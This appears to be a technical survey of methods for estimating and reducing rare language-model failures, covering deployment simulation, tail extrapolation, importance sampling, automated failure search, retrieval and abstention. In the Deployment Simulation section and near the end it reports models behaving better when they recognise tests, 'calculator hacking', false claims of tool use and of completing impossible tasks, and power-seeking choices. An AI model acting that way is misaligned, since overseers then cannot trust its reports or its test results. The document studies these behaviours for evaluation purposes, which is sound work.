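A faulty correction can replace one failure with another. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that this matters little in the long run, because new faults that cause frequent failures show up quickly and those that cause rare failures do little damage. In the experiment with 31 faults, one correction introduced a fault that caused a failure much sooner than the bound predicted, but this hardly affected later progress.

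If the developer corrects each failure type at first sight, a newly introduced type produces an average of one failing answer, whatever its rate, or ten if the developer waits for ten sightings. Correcting a type with a rate of 1 in a billion prevents one failing answer per billion queries. If 1 in 100 such corrections introduces a new failure type, and the developer corrects it after ten sightings, each correction causes an average of 0.1 failing answers. It takes 100 million queries for the correction to prevent that many. If nobody recognises the new failure, however, it keeps producing failing answers.

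Corrections can also introduce new faults, which adds to the work. If each correction creates q new failure types on average, and q is below 1, removing M types takes M/(1 − q) corrections, or 2M when q = 0.5. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most IBM failures to attempts to fix earlier ones, which would imply a high value of q. But Cobb and Mills were arguing for a development method that avoids the usual cycle of debugging, and the finding may not apply to corrections of language models.

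Sometimes a correction doesn't work. Koopman cites a news report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems trained end to end are hard to correct because developers can't easily tell which new data would change a bad behaviour.

### Changing traffic

The model also assumes that each type keeps the same share of traffic. In practice, a type that almost nobody used can become frequent overnight, as the question about eating rocks did. Even if the developer has spent years removing frequent failures, that work gives no protection against a type that had never occurred.

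Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several separate modes of use. When users start using a new mode, the failure rate jumps, because the faults in that part of the program have had no chance to appear. Once users have covered all the modes, the original bound applies again. Similarly, in their data on telephone switches, some of the worst results came after long use, apparently because new installations had different settings or patterns of use that activated new faults.

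Other field data suggest that age alone doesn't determine which faults appear. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the conditions that turned faults into failures changed during that period.

Users may never encounter all of a chatbot's failure modes, because new laws, products and news stories keep creating new queries, many of which soon disappear. Suppose a failure about a news story affects 1 in 50 million queries for one week, on a service with a billion queries a day. It produces about 140 bad answers. A developer who examines 1% of the traffic would expect to see one or two of them, so the failure has practically no chance of reaching a threshold of 10 before people lose interest in the story.

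The next week there is another story, with its own failures. For short-lived topics like these, the relevant N is the traffic during the topic's life, however long the service has existed. These topics can therefore add the same amount to the residual failure rate for years while failures on stable topics decline.

### New model versions

A new model version changes the chance of failure on many queries at once. If it keeps the old corrections and halves the chance of every remaining failure, the residual rate halves immediately. At s = 1.25, finding and correcting individual failures would take 32 times the traffic for the same reduction. General improvements can therefore reduce rare failures far more than corrections to particular queries can.

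A new model version can bring back old failures or introduce new ones. Stored rewrites and lines in a system prompt can carry over, but they may no longer suit the new model. Edits to the old model's weights are lost unless the developer repeats them or includes the same information in the new training data.

A developer can easily retest 50 frequent failures before each release. Retesting 5 million rare ones would require a record of every failure and an automatic way to check the answers. If the corrections for rare failures don't carry over to the next model, N effectively returns to zero for those types. With a new model every ten weeks, the developer would have at most ten weeks of traffic in which to find them.

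## How can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

A developer who tests a model on a million queries and sees no failures can calculate the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result. The developer can't conclude that the rate is zero, even though the Good–Turing estimate would be zero because no failure type appears in the log even once.

If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n queries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

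(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. The result is a 95% upper bound because any higher failure rate would produce a test with no failures less than 5% of the time.

If a million test queries produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. A service that handles a billion queries a day could still produce 3,000 failures daily. The test would probably miss a failure that affects 1 in 10 million queries. To lower the bound to that rate, the developer would need 30 million queries without a failure.

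The bound assumes that the test queries are a random sample of real traffic and that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction r, the bound rises to 3/(rn).

A test with no failures also doesn't distinguish rare queries that always fail from common queries that rarely fail. Methods that try to improve on the 3/n bound usually handle one of these cases better than the other.

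### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests an unreleased model on conversations that users had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, keep the conversation up to each message, and discard everything after it.
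2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a grader for each known kind of misbehaviour to measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 categories, such as harassment, invented facts and false claims about having used a tool.

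The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. It improved the software after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It later corrected two errors in the analysis, and both corrections made the competing methods look better.

#### Direction of change

One of those competing methods uses prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. OpenAI already relied on such prompts when deciding whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues compared this method with Deployment Simulation on categories of forbidden content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Of the 13 such changes across three releases, Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%).

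Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because no model gave a bad answer to any of the prompts about extremism, and so those prompts couldn't show whether the rate for that category would rise or fall. Without the ties, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the prompts got 7. The developer also can't tell before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. On all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and the prompts got 16.

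#### Size of the rates

The other competing method assumed that every rate would not change from the previous model, GPT-5.2. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
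| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In 11 of the 20 categories, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made that assumption hard to improve on. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

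The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast, and GPT-5.2's old rate would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live service. They checked this by using the test software to have GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

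Tool use is hard to reproduce in tests because files and web pages change and an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. For coding agents, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. When this model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services, a version of GPT-5.4 could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources.

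Even an accurate forecast can go out of date. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation.

Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users, so finding no failures would be misleading. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and simulated traffic as tests, but at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of conventional tests.

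#### Public data and the limit on rare failures

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so the team also tried forecasting from 100,000 conversations in the public WildChat dataset. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Using them to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for rough comparisons, but its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and it may work less well for other companies' models.

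None of the 20 categories was very rare. The least common one occurred in 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, which would be 22,000 times a day on a service with a billion queries a day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues likewise write that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million.

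The limit is higher for new kinds of failure that nobody has written a grader for. The team assumed that its automatic search would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 live conversations. The team also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each kind would have to occur about 20 times on average, or roughly once in 35,000 conversations. The 3/n rule gives a limit of 1 in 233,000 for the same number of conversations because it assumes a single occurrence is enough.

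The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Simulation records only whether each answer failed, so a query with a 1% chance of failure usually looks the same as one with no chance. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among a much larger number of queries.

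The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability always gives a higher score. The conversion spreads out values near zero and one. For example, a probability of 1 in a million scores −2.6, 1% scores −1.5 and 50% scores 0.4.

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score at least ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which ln S(ψ) is nearly a straight line at high scores:

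ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score Q(n) that only 1 in n queries reaches, set S equal to 1/n:

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The published paper has ln n − b in the last line, which appears to be a misprint because it doesn't follow from the line before. Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

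Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −5 and b = −14.5.

| n | Score that 1 in n queries reaches | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.98 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | −1.52 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | −1.06 | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.60 | 16% |

The developer can compare the first two rows with the test, while the last two are forecasts. No query in the test failed much more than 1% of the time, but the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about one time in six. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 98% even for the first row.

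#### Accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information, using several Claude models. They generated up to 100,000 queries per topic, made a forecast from a small part of them and compared it with the highest elicitation probability in the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

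Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average difference in probability was small, below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

About 34% of the forecasts were too low. These are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

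Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability understates the real risk. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But this method required sampling at least a million answers.

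The researchers also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest probability that any of these prompts would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking or similar option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points in cases where no prompt in the small test had reached 50%, which are the cases a developer most needs to forecast.

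The worst query isn't the only risk. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has only a 1 in a million chance of failing, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

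All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

### Importance sampling for rare answers

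If a query fails once in 10,000 answers, a developer needs tens of thousands of samples to measure the rate directly. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from a source that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use an altered copy of the model as the source. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability for the altered copy, the estimate from k answers is

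(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the grader finds a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered copy fails once in 10. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be failures. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each of them, each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The total is about 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's failure rate. If the developer sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, the chance of seeing any failure would be only about 5%.

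In practice the ratios vary between answers, and a copy that differs too much from the original gives unreliable estimates. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for the settings that gave the least variation. On five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, their estimates agreed with direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination on two of the models, though they tested only 20 leading questions for each.

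The project also shows that checking only one answer per query can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A precise estimate for one wording may not apply to the rest of its query type. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make the rewordings more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to confirm by direct sampling, but even a large error in it would leave a wide gap between the two.

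They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had wordings in both groups. A new request could behave differently.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The grader's mistakes also affect the estimate. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers, the estimate can't fall much below 1 in 1,000, whatever sampling method the developer uses.

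### Estimating the chance of a rare input

Importance sampling can also search for rare queries. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to 0 to remove all randomness from the answers, then estimated how often a random input would make the model produce a particular token. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as random strings of Python tokens, and the target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

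The models were tiny, with one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by running each on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of the target tokens even once. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling favours inputs that push the model towards the target token, then corrects for having favoured them.
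- Activation extrapolation looks at the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the target token. One version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause failures, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Activation extrapolation could in principle help estimate the probability of failures that are equally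 hard to find.

These experiments differ greatly from chatbot deployment. Real queries aren't strings of independently drawn tokens, and most failures involve a whole answer. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

#### Follow-up work in 2026

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling over inputs often estimates the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because the search finds no input that produces them. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 in 10 activations passes a first threshold, 1 in 10 of those passes a second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability of passing all six is 1 in a million. At each stage, the method generates new variations of the activations that passed,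 so it never relies on sampling a one-in-a-million event directly.

The best method depended on how much underestimates counted relative to overestimates. When both counted equally, the new method beat the best version of activation extrapolation on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a developer checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates.

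Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea of successive thresholds to whole answers from large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method needs only the model's answers and can work with as few as 200. They measured how often a model writes far too much and, for the open models, how often it repeats itself. Software makes the prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, so they are probably unlike anything users write. The estimates varied substantially with how the software made the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The estimates are better suited to comparing models.

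### Rare queries and rare answers

The two failing queries compared earlier illustrate which method suits which kind of rarity. One makes up 1 in 10 million queries and always fails, and the other makes up 1 in 1,000 queries and fails once in 10,000 answers.

| Method | Rare query that always fails | Common query that seldom fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Simulation with a million conversations | About a 10% chance of seeing it | About a 10% chance of seeing it fail |
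| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Can forecast it only if similar queries fail some of the time | Can measure it, but may need tens of thousands of answers |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | No help until someone supplies the query | Can measure it with about 500 to 1,000 answers |
| Estimates over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Designed for this, but tested only on tiny models and artificial inputs | Doesn't apply, because the model always gives the same answer |

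Rare answers to known queries are easier to estimate than rare failing queries, at least for a developer who has the model's weights and a good grader. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation relies on failure probabilities that rise gradually from one query to the next. If 999 test queries never fail and an unseen one always does, the ten highest scores in the test contain no sign of the failing query.

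A developer who suspects that a kind of rare query causes failures can deliberately sample more of it. Williams and colleagues propose this as a future extension of Deployment Simulation, with a correction for the uneven sampling. Suppose questions about obscure people make up 1 in 100,000 queries. A random million queries would contain about ten of them, but a log of a billion would contain about 10,000. If the developer tests 1,000 of these and 300 fail, the failure rate within the group is 30%, give or take 3 percentage points. Multiplying this rate by the group's share of traffic gives about 3 failures per million queries overall. The log doesn't need to include a question about any particular person's birthday, but the developer does have to think of looking for questions about obscure people.

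## What can be done for queries that are never flagged?

A developer who anticipates a group of rare queries can train the model to handle them, even if none are ever flagged. But nobody can anticipate every group. Developers can also have software search for failures, limit the harm from those that remain, or replace the model with a more capable one.

### Training for groups named in advance

Wang and colleagues tried this at Alexa in 2021, with a model that routed requests to applications. They chose 20 rare intents and labelled the training examples using a simple rule for each intent, such as checking whether the recorded intent was "Buy Book".

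One approach adds two components to the model for each intent. The first estimates whether a request belongs to the intent, and the second specialises in routing such requests. When a request probably belongs to a rare intent, the model gives more weight to that intent's routing component.

The original model matched the production system's routing on over 99% of all requests, but its score on the rare intents was about 1.4 percentage points lower. The new components raised the score by about 0.1 points on the rare intents and 0.01 points overall. The production system combined a model with handwritten rules and could itself be wrong, so these scores measure agreement with it rather than correct routing.

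The new components raised the score on any one intent by at most 2 points and made no difference on the five intents with fewer than 1,000 samples. The usual alternative, repeating rare examples more often in training, did worse. It lowered the score on 12 of the 20 intents, in one case by 21 points, while the new components lowered it on only five, by at most 0.7 points. However, every intent needs its own rule and components, and Wang and colleagues warn that 200 intents would make the model considerably more complex.

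The Chinese shopping site Taobao uses a language model to rewrite difficult searches. For example, a search for "self-building blind box" may find few products because sellers write "DIY". In *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 420,000 earlier rewrites and 156,000 written by people. The model then proposed several rewrites for each query. The researchers scored these by the products they found in an offline copy of the search engine, and trained the model further to favour the rewrites with higher scores. Unlike Alexa's rewriting system, this method doesn't need customers to rephrase a failed request.

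In a 14-day live test against Taobao's previous rewriting system, transactions rose by 0.34% overall, 2.52% for long-tail queries and 5.90% for queries with few results. However, Peng and colleagues define long-tail queries by how few of their results are relevant, rather than by how few people send them.

The model is too slow to run during a search, so Taobao stores the model's rewrites in a table. About 70% of queries have no entry there, and a completely new query can't have one. The rewrites also bring in more irrelevant products. In offline tests, 57.7% of products were relevant, compared with 69.6% for the previous system.

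### Automated search for failures

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe software that looks for failures before users meet them. ProbeLLM starts with benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong, then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses between a broad search and a local one, and picks an earlier question to build on.
2. In a broad search, another language model writes a question on a topic unlike those tried so far. In a local search, it changes a detail of the earlier question, such as a name.
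3. The question writer uses web search or Python code to establish the correct answer.
4. The tested model answers, and a grader compares the two answers.

To decide where to search next, ProbeLLM gives each option the score

E/N + β√(ln T / N)

Here N is the number of new questions the software has tried from that option, E is how many of them failed, and T is the number tried from all the options. The first term is larger for options whose questions fail often, and the second is larger for options with few attempts. Suppose questions about chemistry have failed in 6 of 10 attempts and questions about tax law in 1 of 2. With β = 1, chemistry scores 1.10 and tax law scores 1.61, so the software tries tax law next.

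ProbeLLM then clusters the failures using embeddings of both the question and a description of the error. To describe a cluster, a model reads typical failures along with borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help show where the weakness stops.

Across 12 models and five benchmarks, between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced a wrong answer, and each question cost less than $0.10. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 71–90%, compared with 38–67% for AutoDetect, an earlier system. Because the software is designed to find questions that fail, these percentages measure how efficient the search is, not the overall failure rate F.

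Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. The other 6% matter most for strong models. GPT-5.2, for example, failed on 29% of its questions, and faulty reference answers could account for up to a fifth of those failures. Between 32% and 51% of the failures on the five models reported did not fit any cluster, so even a dedicated search leaves many failures with no obvious shared cause.

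#### Narrower failures in newer models

Huang and colleagues report that failures become concentrated in narrower subjects as models improve. The error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure clusters fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerned hyperfine splitting in a kind of spectroscopy.

The cluster counts are weak evidence that failures become more specialised. A model with fewer failures will tend to have fewer clusters, whatever subjects they cover. GPT-5.2 also had ten clusters, not five, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 wrote the questions. In the Mistral family, the error rate fell from 81% to 57% between 2023 and 2025, but both models had 16 clusters. The trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly a few examples such as the spectroscopy cluster.

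### Generated and real queries

A failure found this way matters to users only if somebody asks a similar question. ProbeLLM also needs questions with a definite answer, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared generated and real questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

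| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Pages or documents covered | 165 | 53 |
| Share with no single source page | 0% | 49% |
| Correct page among the top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The generated questions covered far more pages than the students' questions did, including many that no student asked about, so they may reach rare topics well. But they weren't phrased the way students write (e.g. "Timetable?"), and they included none of the questions that the pages couldn't answer.

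Generated queries can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a production system where, judging by generated queries, over 90% of queries needed a more expensive search method, but only 27.8% of real queries did.

Simulated conversations differ from real ones too. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users and compared the simulators' behaviour with that of the users (*Measuring the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*). On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, two groups of real users differed by 0.02–0.03. The closest simulator on coding differed from real users by 0.25. The closest on writing, which had been trained on WildChat, differed by 0.41. The simulators failed to reproduce some real behaviours and produced others that real users didn't show.

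These comparisons cover traffic in general, and the gap could be larger or smaller for rare queries. Developers could partly address this by starting the search from real rare queries, since ProbeLLM accepts any prompts as starting points. They would then know that at least one person had asked something similar.

### Retrieval of sources

A developer can also reduce failures on rare facts by having the system search for relevant text and give it to the model along with the query. If the search finds the fact, the model can use that text instead of relying on what it learned in training.

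Rare subjects remain harder even with retrieval. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system on questions about images. Its accuracy was 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 Wikipedia views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. Of 1,200 failures reviewed by hand, 26% involved subjects missing from the source collection. In another 12%, the collection covered the subject but the search did not find it, and in 8% the model received the right text and still answered wrongly.

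*With Argus Eyes* (2026) argues that search systems also have trouble with rare queries. Those based on embeddings do much worse than keyword search on simple questions about people and places, and they work mainly for the common ones they saw in training. But adding keyword search doesn't always help. In Warsaw, it made no useful difference for the students' short questions, and the combined search took 2.7 seconds per query, eight times as long as the fastest method.

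The Warsaw results also show how popular pages can hide failures in the tail. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have put the correct page in the top five for 54.5% of the students' questions that had one, and none of the three search methods did better.

### Declining to answer

If retrieval finds nothing useful, the model can reply "I don't know". As with Cursor's code suggestions, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is high enough. If a correct answer is worth 1, "I don't know" is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −w, the chance must be above w/(1 + w). That is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 95% if it does 19 times as much harm.

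A model loses fewer right answers when it declines questions that it usually gets wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the term "rejection precision" for the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 80% of questions about obscure people and 5% of questions about famous ones. Declining at random would avoid four wrong answers about obscure people for every right answer lost, but it would lose 19 right answers about famous people for every wrong one avoided.

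To decide whether to answer a rare query, a model needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Rarity alone is a poor reason to decline, because many new queries combine familiar things and are easy to answer.

#### Correct answers lost

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Having 49 percentage points fewer wrong answers is well worth having 2 points fewer right ones, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining.

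*KGHaluBench* (2026) has a similar example, in which two small models each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama-3.1-8B gave false descriptions of 30% of the subjects, compared with 59% for Gemma-2-9B, because it declined far more often. However, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should also tell users where to find the answer.

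The number of correct answers lost can rise sharply as a model becomes more cautious. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), which also used questions about images, a model lost no correct answers when it declined 62% of the questions it should have declined. It lost eight when it declined 74% of them, and 70 when it declined 83%.

Instructions are an easy but imprecise way to make a model more cautious. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to decline when evidence was missing eliminated GPT-4o's false answers, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. Models also don't follow numerical thresholds reliably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the stated threshold was 10%. It also cites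 evidence that an instruction to decline can affect a model more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Referral to a person

Some queries need a person who can look up private records or make a decision. Nearly half of the students' questions in Warsaw had no single source page because they required live data or personal context, or were too ambiguous. Kucia and Gawlik cite experience with Pounce, another university chatbot, as evidence that students with high-stakes questions of this kind need a clear way to reach a person.

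Measured results for referring queries to a person are hard to find, but the staffing needed is easy to estimate. If a service with a billion queries a day refers 1 in 10,000, and each case takes ten minutes, it needs about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. A university department may already have staff who answer such questions.

Referring a user to an expert depends on the same judgement as declining to answer. If the model has high confidence in its answer about a drug dose, it won't refer the user to a pharmacist unless the developer has told it to refer all such questions.

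### More capable models

A more capable model can improve answers to queries that neither the developer nor any search has thought of. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows how quickly models have improved on difficult factual questions. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics, including law, health and engineering. The paper that introduced it, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), defines the main score as

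100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Declining to answer neither gains nor loses points. In November 2025, the best model was Claude 4.1 Opus, with a score of 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 67%, and its score of 43 implies that about 24% of its answers were wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right, and partially answered or declined the rest. That share of wrong answers was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. The Decoder also noted in 2025 that some models with strong general scores did badly on this test because they guessed too much. A developer who upgrades to handle rare queries better should therefore check whether the new model guesses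 or declines when it can't answer correctly.

#### Rare and common queries after an upgrade

The best way to compare how an upgrade affects rare and common queries would be to run the old and new models on the same traffic log and group the results by traffic share. The available evidence is mostly about obscure facts. Li found that newer open models know no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. An upgrade that mainly improves reasoning should therefore help more with unusual combinations of familiar things than with the birthdays of obscure people.

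An upgrade can also break answers that used to be right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these "negative flips" and defines their rate as

P(new model is wrong | old model was right)

Suppose the old model answers 80% of queries correctly, the new one answers 90% correctly, and the negative flip rate is 5%, meaning the new model fails on 5% of the queries the old one got right. The upgrade then corrects 14% of all queries and breaks 4%. Failures fall by half, but 40% of the remaining failures are new. According to the paper's title, no single signal predicts these flips for all models, so a developer can't simply retest the queries most at risk.

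Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Replacing a search component can also cause negative flips, and *RAGFlip* (2026) tests whether keeping some results from the old keyword search reduces them.

### High-harm and harmless rare queries

The same remedy can be worthwhile for a rare question about drug doses and wasteful for one about an obscure film.

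| Remedy | Rare queries with high harm | The mass of harmless rare queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training for named groups | Worthwhile if experts can name the group and supply examples | Impractical, because there are too many groups |
| Automated search | Worthwhile in a chosen subject with answers that experts can check | Useful mainly for finding shared causes |
| Retrieval | Useful with trusted sources, if the model declines when they lack the answer | Useful when the extra delay is acceptable |
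| Declining | Justifies a high threshold, even if many correct answers are lost | Justifies only a low threshold |
| Referral | Worth the staff time | Usually too expensive |
| A more capable model | Helpful, but the developer should retest known dangerous queries | Probably the best option, because it can improve many answers at once |

A developer can accept some errors on harmless queries and concentrate on general improvements. Lowering the overall failure rate is not enough for dangerous queries, because a new model could halve that rate and still give a wrong dose where the old model gave the right one.

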